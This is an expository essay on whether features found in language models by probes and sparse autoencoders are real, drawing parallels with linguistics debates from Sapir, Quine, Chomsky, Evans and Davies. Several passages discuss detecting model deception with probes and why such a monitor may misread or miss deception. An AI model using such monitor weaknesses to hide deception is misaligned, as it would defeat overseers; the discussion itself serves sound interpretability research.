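# Whether features found in language models are real or artefacts of the analyst's theory

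## What a feature is and what it means to call one real

In research on language models, a feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal numbers that an analyst says stands for some property, such as plural number, legal language, honesty or deception. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how these models work internally, have named thousands of features. It is often unclear whether a given feature is part of how the model works or only part of how the analyst describes it.

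Linguists argued over the same question for much of the twentieth century: whether the constructs in their theories, the categories and rules that nobody observes directly, exist in speakers' heads. A construct has psychological reality if it is part of how speakers process language, not just how linguists describe it.

### From text to activations

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a correction to every vector, based on that vector and those of earlier tokens. The vector for "bank" therefore comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text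 and starts again.

An activation is the vector the model produces at a given layer for a given piece of text. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, this vector has 2,304 numbers, none of them labelled. Training adjusts the model's computations to improve its output, and any organisation in the activations is a by-product.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model's activations differ when it deceives. She collects a thousand answers, half of them honest and half deceptive, records the activation h for each at one layer, and marks the honest answers 1 and the deceptive ones 0. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a score from h:

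p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its weight. The number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any total t into a value between 0 and 1, which the analyst reads as the probability that the answer is honest. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Statisticians call this procedure logistic regression, and neuroscientists who apply it to brain recordings call it decoding analysis. *Represented but misread* (2026) sets out this correspondence in its glossary.

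In a toy case, an activation has two numbers instead of 2,304, w is (2, −1) and b is −0.5. An activation of (1.5, 0.5) gives a total of 2 and a score of about 0.88, so the probe sorts it with the honest answers. An activation of (0.2, 1.4) gives −1.5 and a score of about 0.18. On a graph, w is an arrow, called the "honesty direction", and the score rises as activations lie further along it. The analyst then tries the probe on answers she held back from training. If it sorts those well too, honesty (or something that goes along with it in her examples) is decodable.

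A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that the analyst trains on the model's activations, and its rationale is the superposition hypothesis: that a model packs more features into an activation than the activation has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and having only a few present at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form. An encoder converts the activation, here written x, into a much longer list z:

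z = ReLU(Ex + c)

E and c are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

x ≈ Dz + b

Each column of D is one direction in a learned dictionary, and the matching entry of z gives the amount of that direction to add. Training looks for the values that make this quantity smallest on average:

‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which drives most entries of z to zero. It is the sum of those entries multiplied by a number λ that the analyst picks. Some variants drop the penalty and limit the number of active entries directly. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens of text, and set the number of directions active at a time to values from 80 to 320.

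Researchers find the directions first and name them afterwards. They gather the texts on which a direction is most active and look for what those texts have in common, or have another language model propose a description. Early work on small models identified dictionary features for DNA sequences and legal terminology this way. Similarly, a person would label one of the 73,728 directions "deception" after reading the texts that activate it and finding that most of them contain lies.

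An intervention changes an activation on purpose to see how the model's output changes. Ablation removes a feature. If v is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, the analyst replaces the activation h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Steering strengthens the feature by replacing h with h + αv for a chosen strength α. With a dictionary feature, the analyst can instead set its entry in z to zero, or raise it, and then rebuild the activation.

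### Where the analyst's theory enters

The labels come from a theory of honesty. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date is not lying, but a model that gives a false answer in the voice of a fictional swindler may or may not be. The analyst decides such cases before training the probe, and different decisions would have produced a different direction. How she collects examples matters as much. The easiest way to get deceptive answers is to instruct the model to deceive, but then every deceptive answer follows such an instruction, and the probe may have learned to detect the instruction instead of the deception.

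Both methods also assume that features are straight directions. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and its answer is honest when they have the same sign and deceptive when they don't. No straight line separates the honest cases from the deceptive ones, but a slightly more flexible classifier would. A property may therefore still be present in some other form when a linear probe fails to detect it.

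The effect of the sparsity penalty is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one direction for plurals and another, at right angles to it, for animals, and that it processes the word "dogs". A dictionary containing these two directions, each of length one, can rebuild the activation exactly, with entries of z that add up to 2. A dictionary with a single direction for plural animals, midway between them, can also rebuild it exactly, with one entry of √2, or about 1.41. The second dictionary has a lower penalty, so where such words are common, training tends to produce the combined direction, even though we assumed the model has no such feature.

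A feature's name is an interpretation of a sample of the text that activates it. A direction whose twenty strongest activations are all on lies may also activate, more weakly, on jokes, denials and courtroom scenes.

### Phonemes, phrases and speakers

The constructs that linguists argued about include phonemes, constituents and transformations. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words in a language. The p in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the p in "spin" does not, but English speakers treat them as one sound because the puff never distinguishes one English word from another. The difference between p and b does, as in "pin" and "bin". A constituent is a group of words that works as a unit. In "The guard checked my pass", "my pass" is a constituent, since "it" can replace it, but "guard checked" is not. A transformation is a rule that turns one sentence structure into another.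 In an analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011) gives as an illustration, "My pass was checked by the guard" starts from much the same underlying structure as the active sentence. Movement rules then shift "the guard" towards the end and "my pass" to the front. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky typically regard such operations as mentally real.

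Chomsky also separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge, which is affected by limited memory, haste and distraction. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" obeys the rules of English, but hardly anyone can follow it. On Chomsky's view, this difficulty comes from performance and is not evidence against the rules. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes claims of psychological reality harder to test, because experimenters observe only performance, and a defender of a rule can attribute an unfavourable result to memory or inattention.

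In 1933, the American linguist Edward Sapir made the classic argument that phonemes are real. He reasoned that if people hear phonemes where a phonetician hears sounds, speakers without linguistic training should make errors in which they get the sound wrong but the phoneme right. He had met such errors while teaching speakers of unwritten languages to write those languages.

One of Sapir's pupils, Tony Tillohash, spoke Southern Paiute, a language of Utah and Arizona. Sapir gave him the word for "at the water", which sounds roughly like "pava", with the v made by both lips, and asked him to divide it into syllables. Tillohash said "pa", paused, and said "pa" again. The second "pa" is the form that the ending meaning "at" has in the grammar, but nobody pronounces it that way in speech, because a p often softens after a vowel in Southern Paiute and this ending always follows another syllable.

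John Whitney, a speaker of Sarcee in Alberta, insisted that the words for "this one" and "it makes a sound" were quite different, though Sapir heard them as identical. Whitney felt a t at the end of the second word, but when he repeated it he had to admit that he could neither hear the t nor feel his tongue making it. Sapir later worked out that a t does appear in that word when certain endings follow. He compared the British pronunciation of "sawed" and "soared", which sound the same but feel different to speakers because they pronounce an r in "soaring".

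In another case, Alex Thomas, who wrote his native Nootka fluently, had learned to mark p and similar consonants with an exclamation point when they were pronounced with a catch in the throat. Sapir spelled an m with such a catch differently, because the throat opens before the lips in that sound but after them in the p. Thomas wrote the m with an exclamation point anyway. Nootka grammar supported his spelling, since the same endings that turn a plain p into its throat-catch version do the same to m.

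These errors matter because the sounds alone do not explain them, but it is less certain that they are evidence for *phonemes*. Mühlhäusler's *The Reality of Sapir's Psychological Reality of the Phoneme* recounts two objections that W. Freeman Twaddell made in 1935. The first was that Sapir had not reported how Tillohash wrote the other p-like sounds of his language. If Tillohash wrote them all as p, he was giving one response to different sounds, and Sapir had no support for his view that the soft sound was more closely related to the plain p. The second was that Whitney's phantom t, if it was evidence of any mental unit, was evidence of one the size of a word or a class of word forms. Something in Whitney's mind produced the error, but it may not have been a phoneme.

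Mühlhäusler's own objection, from 1983, is about the choice of informants. In letters written in the 1970s by speakers of Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea, he found the word for "think" spelled "tigtig", "tingting" and "tintin" in a single letter. Writers also included vowels that make no difference to meaning and that, on Sapir's account, they should have ignored. Mühlhäusler suspected that Sapir had been lucky in his pupils or that the artificial setting had shaped their answers. The biographical memoir *Edward Sapir* gives this some support, describing Tillohash as a gifted analyst of his own language who had worked with Sapir since 1910. The letters are not decisive, because their writers had seen several competing spelling standards, as Mühlhäusler allows, and that alone could make a person inconsistent. He concluded that Sapir was right to credit speakers with abstract knowledge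 but wrong to place it all at the level of the phoneme.

### "God's truth" and "hocus-pocus"

Twaddell held that phonemes are fictions. Bach, in *Structural Linguistics and the Philosophy of Science*, preferred to call them hypothetical constructs. The difference matters because a hypothesis may turn out to be true. In 1952 Fred Householder gave the two attitudes the names still used for them. A "God's truth" linguist believes that a language has a structure and tries to find it. A "hocus-pocus" linguist believes that the analyst imposes the structure on the data, and judges it only by how well it organises them.

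Later writers have disagreed about what separates God's-truth linguistics from hocus-pocus. For MacWhinney (1999), in *hocus-pocus, God's Truth, and grammar with a "G"*, the difference was whether theorists believed in their own constructs, so a God's-truth linguist could be completely wrong. Itkonen (1999), in *hocus-pocus, God's truth*, reserved "God's truth" for linguists who succeed, at least in part, in capturing what is in the mind. He considered both approaches legitimate. His example of hocus-pocus was Pāṇini, the ancient Sanskrit grammarian, who did not care about psychological reality but whom Itkonen ranked as perhaps the best grammarian ever. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes a position in between, that linguistic theory is real on its own level even where its relation to the underlying mechanism is unclear.

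Rastall (2016), in *Is linguistic structure an illusion?*, sides with the sceptics. One analyst counts 45 phonemes in southern British English and another counts 25, and listening to more speech won't settle which is right, because they have different theories of what a phoneme is. Rastall argues more generally that a method can be applied successfully to a language even if its constructs aren't real. A phonemic analysis presupposes phonemes, so finding some is not evidence that speakers have them.

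A sparse autoencoder is likewise trained to produce a dictionary of directions from whatever activations it receives, so the dictionary's existence is no evidence that the model uses those directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries reconstruct activations from a few directions nearly as well as fully trained ones, which weakens the evidence that accurate reconstruction provides.

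### Three claims about one direction

An analyst who says that she has found the honesty direction in a model may mean any of three things:

1. The information is *decodable*: a probe can tell honest from deceptive answers by their activations.
2. The information is *used*: the model's output depends on that direction.
3. The information is used *in the role that its label names*: the direction does in the model what honesty is supposed to do.

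Good scores on new answers support the claim that honesty is decodable, provided that the probe does better than it would if there were no honesty to find. They don't show whether the model uses the information. A thermometer on an engine's casing may predict the engine's speed quite well, but removing it doesn't change the speed. *Represented but misread* measures decodability and use separately, by training a probe to predict the truth from the activations and comparing the model's own answers with the same truth. The probe can do well even where the answers do badly. This gap resembles the one between competence and performance, but only roughly, because a probe may extract information that the model doesn't know.

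To show that the model uses the information, the analyst has to intervene. If she ablates the direction and the model then deceives more or less often, its output depended on something along that direction. (The philosopher W. V. Quine made a related distinction between rules that merely fit behaviour and rules that guide it.) But that something may not be honesty. Suppose the deceptive answers in her examples were also more hesitant, and the direction controls how confidently the model speaks. The probe would score well and steering would change the answers, but "honesty" would still be the wrong name, much as "phoneme" may have been the wrong name for whatever made John Whitney feel a t. *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (2025) similarly warns that a model may distinguish two similar grammatical constructions without interpreting the difference correctly.

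The label "honesty" is correct only if the direction tracks honesty separately from the traits that usually occur with it. The direction should distinguish a confident lie from a confident truth, and a lie from a sincere mistake, including in conversations where nobody has told the model to deceive and on subjects absent from the training examples. Steering along it should change whether the model's statements match what it represents as true, not just make the model more cautious or more likely to refuse. An analyst who only wants to sort answers similar to those in her sample doesn't need most of these properties, and can call the direction whatever is convenient. She needs all of them to infer from a low deception reading that the model is not deceiving anyone.

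## Rules that fit behaviour and rules that guide it

The gap between the information a probe can read and the information a model uses has a precedent in the philosophy of language. In 1970 W. V. Quine asked what it could mean to say that speakers follow one set of grammatical rules when a different set describes their speech equally well.

### Two grammars for the same sentences

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that they were extensionally equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences, though he admitted that the real grammars differ at some points. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the Latin-style grammar and boys at another from Jespersen's, and in the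 end they all sound alike.

Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys because both describe it correctly, but each guides only half of them, since a grammar guides a boy only if it helps cause what he says. In Quine's strict sense, a rule guides a speaker only if he knows it and can state it. The speech of native English speakers also fits both grammars, but neither guides them, apart from a few rules they remember from school. A falling stone also fits the law of falling bodies, though it contains no statement of the law.

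Quine challenged Chomsky and his followers, who held a position between fitting and guiding. They thought native speakers follow rules they cannot state, so one of two extensionally equivalent grammars could be right and the other wrong. Quine accepted that speakers have unconscious habits. People constantly produce sentences they have never heard, so they must have some general way of building them, and he thought this too obvious to count as a claim. But he questioned whether speakers unconsciously prefer one system of rules to an equivalent one.

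A defender might say that the rivals to a good grammar are always hopelessly complicated, so speakers presumably all have the simple one. Quine replied that linguists can then carry on as before, looking for the simplest system that yields the right sentences, and the claim about speakers' minds adds nothing to their task. The claim adds something only if rival systems differ appreciably and are about equally manageable. Mathematics gives some reason to expect such rivals, since the same theorems often follow from different sets of axioms.

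Quine reduced the problem to a sentence with three parts, ABC. One grammar builds it from AB and C, and the other from A and BC. For "The guard checked my pass", the first grammar joins "the guard checked" to "my pass", and the second joins "the guard" to "checked my pass". Both grammars allow the sentence. Quine argued that asking speakers which grouping is real doesn't help, because the linguist does not yet know what the question means. She is looking for a test of what counts as a real constituent, and the speaker would need the same test to answer her. Sapir's evidence from Tony Tillohash avoids this circle because it consists of how Tillohash divided a word, not his opinion about phonemes.

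Quine wanted evidence of that general kind. He reasoned that if one grammar guides speakers and an equivalent one doesn't, the difference must show up in how speakers are disposed to behave in observable circumstances, and accepting or rejecting sentences cannot reveal it. He suggested looking at which transformations or inferences speakers accept, and he allowed that an inquiry might convince him. In the meantime linguists could keep their diagrams of sentence structure, because rules for building new sentences are easier to state in terms of the structure of earlier ones, but this convenience is no reason to think that speakers have the diagrams in mind.

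### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky answered that Quine had described the ordinary condition of science. Any finite body of evidence is compatible with more than one theory, in physics as much as in linguistics, and physicists don't conclude that there is no fact about which theory is true. If two grammars allow the same sentences, linguists should look for other evidence, such as how children learn the language, which ambiguities speakers notice or what rules other languages require. (On his view, calling the best-supported grammar "psychologically real" adds nothing to calling it true.)

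The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that linguists had already settled cases like ABC. *Depiction and Composition*, a book chapter on whether pictures have a grammar, quotes him as saying that "loves Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary" but "John loves" is not, and that anyone who wants details should ask the nearest linguistics department. A linguist might cite "The guard checked my pass, and the inspector did so too", where "did so" stands in for "checked my pass". English has no similar expression that stands in for "the guard checked".

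This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both of Quine's grammars allow all the same sentences, including the one with "did so". The example shows at most that one grammar gives a neater account of that sentence, and whatever goes on in speakers' heads may not be neat. The tests also conflict, since "the guard checked" behaves like a unit in "The guard checked, and the inspector stamped, my pass".

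Evidence about learning or reading time is more promising, since two grammars with the same sentences may go with different predictions about it. Chomsky was therefore right that grammars can be equivalent on one kind of evidence and not on another. But a grammar makes no predictions about learning or time until someone adds an account of what has to be going on inside a speaker for that grammar to be the right one. A theory of electrons is at least a claim that there are electrons. It is less clear what the grouping A + BC claims to be present in a speaker, and Quine's demand for a criterion was partly a demand to be told. (Kent Johnson, another philosopher, later proposed treating as real only what all the equivalent grammars share.)

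### A language of a hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans offered a criterion in 1981, using a miniature language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a refers to John and b to Harry, while the predicate F means "is bald" and G means "is happy". So Fa means John is bald, and Gb means Harry is happy.

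A theory of meaning for this language is a set of axioms from which one can work out the conditions under which each sentence is true. One such theory is a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One axiom states that Fa is true exactly when John is bald, another that Gb is true exactly when Harry is happy, and the other 98 follow the same pattern.

Another theory has 21 axioms. Ten give the references of the names, ten give the conditions under which the predicates apply to something, and the last is a rule of combination, by which a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to what its name refers to. For example, b refers to Harry and G applies to whatever is happy, so by the rule Gb is true if and only if Harry is happy. The list gives the same result in one step. The two theories agree on all 100 sentences, which again raises Quine's question of what could make it true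 that a speaker follows one and not the other.

Evans answers that a speaker follows the word-by-word theory if she has a separate disposition for each word. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains why this needs a strong notion of disposition. In a weak sense, someone who has memorised 100 separate sentences is also disposed to take every sentence containing the name *a* to be about John. Evans therefore required an underlying state that causes all the judgements in the pattern. The list then requires 100 states, each responsible for one sentence. The word-by-word theory requires 20 states, each contributing to ten sentences, and each sentence depends on two of them.

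The two arrangements lead to different patterns of learning. A speaker might learn only ten of the language's 100 sentences, which together use each name and each predicate once. If she has a state for each word and can tell names from predicates, she can understand the other 90 without further teaching, but if she has a state for each sentence, she understands only the ten she learned.

Loss works in a similar way. If an injury destroys a speaker's state for the name a, she can no longer understand the ten of the 100 sentences that contain it, such as Fa and Ga. If she also loses the state for F, she stops understanding nine more. A speaker with a separate state for each sentence loses only one sentence for each state destroyed, so she might no longer understand Fa but still understand both Ga and Fb.

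Evans's proposal meets Quine's demand for evidence beyond well-formedness. It also defines "guiding" in a way that doesn't require speakers to state the rules. On his account, a theory guides a speaker if the connections between its axioms and its sentences match the connections between her internal states and her judgements. Evans thought neurophysiology could settle whether they match. Wright replied that evidence about learning and loss would have to come first, because it would determine which neurophysiological account to accept. His point also applies to language models. Researchers can record every number in an activation, but whether to count several numbers as one state depends partly on what happens when they change together.

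Wright also observed that the philosophers who wrote theories of meaning for English had hardly looked at data on learning and loss, the evidence that Evans had said would show whether a theory guides speakers. They relied on their sense of what sentences mean, and generally adopted the categories of the logician Gottlob Frege.

### Twenty axioms or twenty-one

Evans counted 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. He had no state for the rule of combination, and Wright traced this to the way Evans had defined the others. On Evans's definition, knowing what a refers to means being disposed to judge, of any sentence that joins a to a predicate one knows, that it is true if and only if John has the corresponding property. That disposition already includes the ability to combine words, so the rule gets no state of its own. But without the rule, nobody can derive the meaning of any sentence from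 the other 20 axioms. Wright concluded that Evans had not explained what it means for a speaker to follow the 21-axiom theory.

A third theory needs no separate rule for combining names and predicates, because it builds that rule into each predicate's axiom. Its axiom for F is that a sentence joining F to a name is true if and only if the thing the name refers to is bald. With ten axioms for predicates and ten for names, the theory has 20. In a 1987 paper, the philosopher Martin Davies asked whether this "five per cent difference" between 20 axioms and 21 could matter.

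Davies required the derivations in a theory to mirror the causes of a speaker's judgements, a requirement known as the mirror constraint. *Interpreting Images*, a companion chapter to *Depiction and Composition*, explains it in terms of whole sentences. If the axioms that give the meanings of some sentences are enough to give the meaning of another, then the states that explain the speaker's understanding of the first sentences must also be enough to explain her understanding of the other. For example, the axioms behind "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" are enough to derive the meaning of "Harry is happy", so a speaker who follows the word-by-word theory and understands the first two sentences already has what she needs to understand the third. Because this version refers only to whole sentences, it also avoids a circle that Wright had found in Evans's definitions, where knowing a name depended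 on knowing predicates and vice versa.

Davies then described a case that satisfies the constraint for the wrong reason. A person has a hundred compartments in her brain, each holding the meaning of one sentence. By coincidence, they form a grid in which sentences in the same row share a name and sentences in the same column share a predicate. Nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns, so if a row is blocked, she loses all ten sentences containing one name. She has only a list of sentence meanings, but her losses look exactly like those of a speaker with a state for each word.

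To exclude this case, Davies added a condition about revision. When a speaker changes her mind about what one sentence means, the change should carry over to the other sentences that share the relevant axiom. If a speaker with a state for each word learns that the word "a" refers to Jack and not to John, her understanding changes for all ten sentences that contain it. In the grid of compartments, changing the contents of one compartment doesn't affect the other 99.

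According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on this debate, Davies also used revision to distinguish 20 axioms from 21. Suppose speakers of the miniature language begin to use every sentence to talk about the past, so that Fa comes to mean that John *was* bald. If the rule of combination is a single state, one change to it shifts all 100 sentences. If each predicate has its own version of the rule, the shift takes ten changes, and a speaker halfway through will use five predicates in the new way and five in the old. The extra axiom can therefore make a difference that is visible while the language is changing, but not in a record of which sentences the speaker understands on a given day.

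The essay suggests that the added condition may not be enough, because there might be an equivalent of the nutrient case for revision. One is easy to construct. Suppose the compartments have a copying mechanism that responds to a change from John to Jack in one sentence by making the same change along the whole row. Revisions would then spread as Davies requires, although the brain would still hold 100 separate meanings. A defender could say that the mechanism has to pick out what the name contributes, and is therefore a common cause of the right kind. That seems fair as an account of how the speaker *updates* her understanding, but the mechanism plays no part when she simply understands a sentence. If it stopped working, she would still understand all 100 sentences and would lose only the ability to revise them together.

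### Whether the shared states concern meaning

Wright objected more generally that even if one internal state is involved in understanding all ten sentences that contain a, it need not carry the information that a refers to John. The state might respond only to the shape of the word. One could keep the list of 100 axioms and add a hypothesis about wiring, that a single state contributes to understanding every sentence that contains a. This would account for all the evidence about learning and loss without mentioning reference.

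*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* gives the philosopher Alexander Miller's answer, which is that a theory required to yield the right meaning for every sentence is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a whole, but it does less to justify the label on a particular state. Suppose that disabling one component of a language model makes it fail on every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. The component might store the tower's location, or it might only recognise the name. Editing the component is more informative than disabling it. If the edited model places the tower in Rome but still gives its correct height, the component probably has something to do with location. If the model starts giving the height of a different building, the edit has more likely affected which object the name refers to.

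Evans did not think that speakers *believe* the axioms, although he used the phrase "tacit knowledge", meaning knowledge that a person uses but cannot state. He compared the case with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. We may say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but the only sign of this "belief" is that it avoids the food. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may keep it from her children, feed it to an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. The state that corresponds to an axiom is more like the rat's, because all it does is help the speaker understand sentences. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that the state isn't knowledge of any kind. One can accept this and still ask whether the state guides behaviour, since a cause need not be a belief. But finding such a state in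 a language model would not show that the model has a corresponding belief.

Wright preferred to compare speakers with homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon finds its way home, a scientist might write a program that turns what the bird can sense into a direction to fly, and then investigate how the bird's body carries out that program. Nobody would suppose that the pigeon knows the program, and there is no reason to expect its brain to have a separate state for each line. The comparison loosens Evans's requirement of a separate state for each word, though Wright admitted that it doesn't explain what it is for a physical system to "embody" a piece of information. It also suggests that a system may follow a rule through several components working together, even if researchers find no single component that corresponds to the rule.

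### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 Davies asked whether artificial neural networks could have tacit knowledge of rules. Networks then were far smaller than today's language models, but they also stored what they had learned in numerical weights rather than written rules. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) explains Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

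The condition of semantic description requires that the network's inputs and outputs stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the name "Paris" do. Causal systematicity, the condition closest to Evans's idea, requires that when several cases share a pattern, a single internal cause is responsible for all of them. Every prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower should lead to "Paris" through the same component, and prompts about the Brandenburg Gate should lead to "Berlin" through another. A network that had memorised each prompt separately might give the same answers but would fail this condition.

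The third condition, syntactic structure, is that the inputs in a pattern must share some physical property that causes the network to process them in the same way. "Syntactic" does not refer to grammar here. A key opens a lock because of its shape, whatever its owner intends. Similarly, the fact that two prompts are about the same tower can affect the network only through the numbers that represent them, so those numbers must have something in common that triggers the common cause.

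Davies thought that neural networks fail to meet this requirement. A traditional computer program can use the same symbol for coffee every time. A network with distributed representations spreads each item over many units, in a pattern that varies with the context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same internal cause is at work in both cases. Davies therefore concluded that such networks cannot have tacit knowledge of rules.

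This verdict was severe because it put a network that can handle new sentences in the same class as a table of memorised answers, even though that ability distinguished the two kinds of speaker in Evans's example.

### Budding's weaker condition

Budding accepts semantic description and causal systematicity unchanged, but loosens the third condition. She argues that inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property, as long as the model represents them with nearby vectors. A model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. She argues that this closeness allows a model to recognise related inputs and directs them towards the same internal processing.

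Budding's main evidence that this happens comes from experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited single facts in language models, including an early one called GPT-J. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to another city, the model usually gave the new location even when the prompt was reworded, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. One model edited to place the tower in Berlin mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to other wordings, and some affected facts they shouldn't have. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits at other places in the model worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored.

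The weakened condition has a problem of its own, which is that closeness and shared causes can come apart. Take activations with just three numbers, and suppose that the first number is 3 whenever the text mentions coffee and 0 otherwise:

| Text | Activation | Distance from "drinking coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| drinking coffee | (3, 1, 0) | 0 |
| a cup of coffee | (3, −2, 4) | 5 |
| drinking tea | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |

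The activation for "drinking coffee" is closer to the one for "drinking tea" than to the one for the other coffee phrase. But a later part of the model that reads only the first number will respond to the two coffee phrases in the same way and to the tea phrase differently. The coffee phrases have an identical value along one direction, even though their activations as a whole are far apart. This value is the kind of shared property Davies asked for, so a network with distributed representations could meet his original condition. The shared property would be a feature in the sense that interpretability researchers use the word.

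Language models automatically meet the strict condition in one respect, because a token normally has the same embedding in every text before the layers adjust it to the context. This helps with repeated words but not with paraphrases. "The Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built" share few tokens, so if a single cause handles both, the shared property must arise in the layers. Whether it does has to be tested by experiments on the particular model.

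A model may also process two inputs differently even when they are close together. "The tower is in Paris" and "The tower is not in Paris" differ by one short word and may well have similar activations, but a model that answers questions correctly has to treat them differently. Even when a model gives two close inputs the same answer, it may not be following a general rule. For example, a machine could store 100 sentences with their meanings and match each new input to the nearest stored sentence. It would cope with many paraphrases and satisfy something like Budding's condition, but it would be using a list rather than a general rule.

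For the same reason, the editing experiments are less decisive than they first appear. When a change to one fact carries over to its paraphrases, this shows that the model has not stored each wording separately. But it tests only one square of Evans's grid, and a speaker with a list of 100 axioms would pass too, provided that she recognised different wordings of the same sentence. The Brandenburg Gate example goes further, since the model combined the new location with other information about Berlin. To support the word-by-word theory, researchers would have to change something that several facts share and find that all of those facts change. The edits do give some support to Budding's more modest claim that models have tacit knowledge of individual facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is.

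### Evans's test for a language model

A researcher could build the grid directly by picking ten landmarks and ten properties, such as city, height and year of completion, and checking that the model answers all 100 questions correctly. She then disables one internal component, such as a direction in the activations, and asks the questions again. If the component stands for one landmark, only the ten questions about that landmark should fail. If it stands for a property, only the ten questions about that property should fail. A single failure would suggest that the model had memorised that answer separately, and failures scattered over the whole grid would suggest general damage.

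Even if all ten answers fail when the component is removed, the component could merely be supplying something they all need, as with the blocked nutrients. The researcher can check this by replacing the component's contribution instead of removing it, for example with the value the model computes for a different landmark. If the component identifies the landmark, the model should now give the other landmark's city, height and year of completion. There is no reason to expect those particular answers if the component only supplies something that every answer needs.

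An absence of failures is harder to interpret. As Budding points out, neural networks often have several layers that do similar work, so a model may answer correctly after losing a component it normally uses. The researcher may have to disable several components together before a pattern appears.

The same design can test a supposed deception feature. The cases that share the pattern are deceptive answers about unrelated subjects and situations, such as a false alibi, a false account balance and a false report of a finished task. If the feature guides the model's behaviour, disabling it should change all these answers and leave honest answers to similar questions unchanged.

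## Testing grammatical constructs by the time and memory they cost

Quine asked for evidence about speakers' grammars beyond which sentences they accept. In the 1960s psychologists tried to supply it by measuring how long people took to process different kinds of sentence and how much memory the sentences used. Their main idea, later known as the derivational theory of complexity, was that a sentence is harder to process the more transformations the grammar needs to derive it.

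### A price for each transformation

In the grammar that Chomsky published in 1957, simple active statements are "kernel" sentences, and optional transformations turn them into sentences of other kinds.

| Sentence | Optional transformations |
|---|---|
| The guard checked my pass. | none |
| The guard did not check my pass. | negative |
| My pass was checked by the guard. | passive |
| My pass was not checked by the guard. | passive and negative |

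These are relations between sentences, and they imply nothing about what happens when somebody hears one. In 1963 Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller wrote that the grammar would be more plausible as psychology if people's performance turned out to depend on the number and complexity of the transformations. An assumption that connects a theoretical construct to something measurable is called a linking hypothesis. Here the linking hypothesis was that listeners recover a sentence's underlying structure by undoing its transformations one after another, and that each one takes time or memory. If undoing a passive takes an amount p and undoing a negative takes n, a passive negative should take p + n more than its kernel sentence.

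The early results fitted the grammatical theory well. In *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics*, Fortis (2023) describes a 1964 experiment in which Miller and Kathryn McKean timed people as they converted sentences from one kind into another. Changing an active sentence into a passive took about as long when the sentence was negative as when it was affirmative, and making both changes at once took roughly as long as the two separate changes combined. But the experimenters had told the participants to transform the sentences, so the results don't show that people make these transformations when they ordinarily read or hear a sentence.

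Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock avoided this problem in 1965 by measuring memory. Their participants heard a sentence followed by a list of unrelated words and tried to repeat both. The more transformations the sentence had, the fewer of the words they recalled, as if each transformation took up space in memory. Such comparisons are fair only if the sentences match in other respects, such as length, a point Pereplyotchik makes about a similar prediction in *Psychosyntax* (2017). A passive, for example, is normally longer than the corresponding active.

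### Passives that cost nothing extra

In 1966 Dan Slobin asked people to match sentences with pictures and timed their answers. Some sentences were reversible, like "The boy was hit by the girl". Either child could have hit the other, so the listener needs the grammar to find out who did it. Others were non-reversible, like "The flowers are being watered by the girl", where only the girl could be doing the watering. For the non-reversible sentences, people responded to passives as quickly as to actives. Both kinds of passive have the passive transformation in their derivation, so either the transformation doesn't add a fixed amount of time or listeners can skip it when they already know who is likely to have done what.

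Fodor and Garrett reported in 1967 that people found "The first shot the tired soldier the mosquito bit fired missed" easier to understand than the same sentence without its adjectives. (The mosquito bit the soldier, the soldier fired the shot, and the shot missed.) In the grammar of the time, "the tired soldier" came from "the soldier who was tired", so the adjectives added transformations. But they also gave clues about which noun went with which verb, which apparently helped more than the extra transformations hurt.

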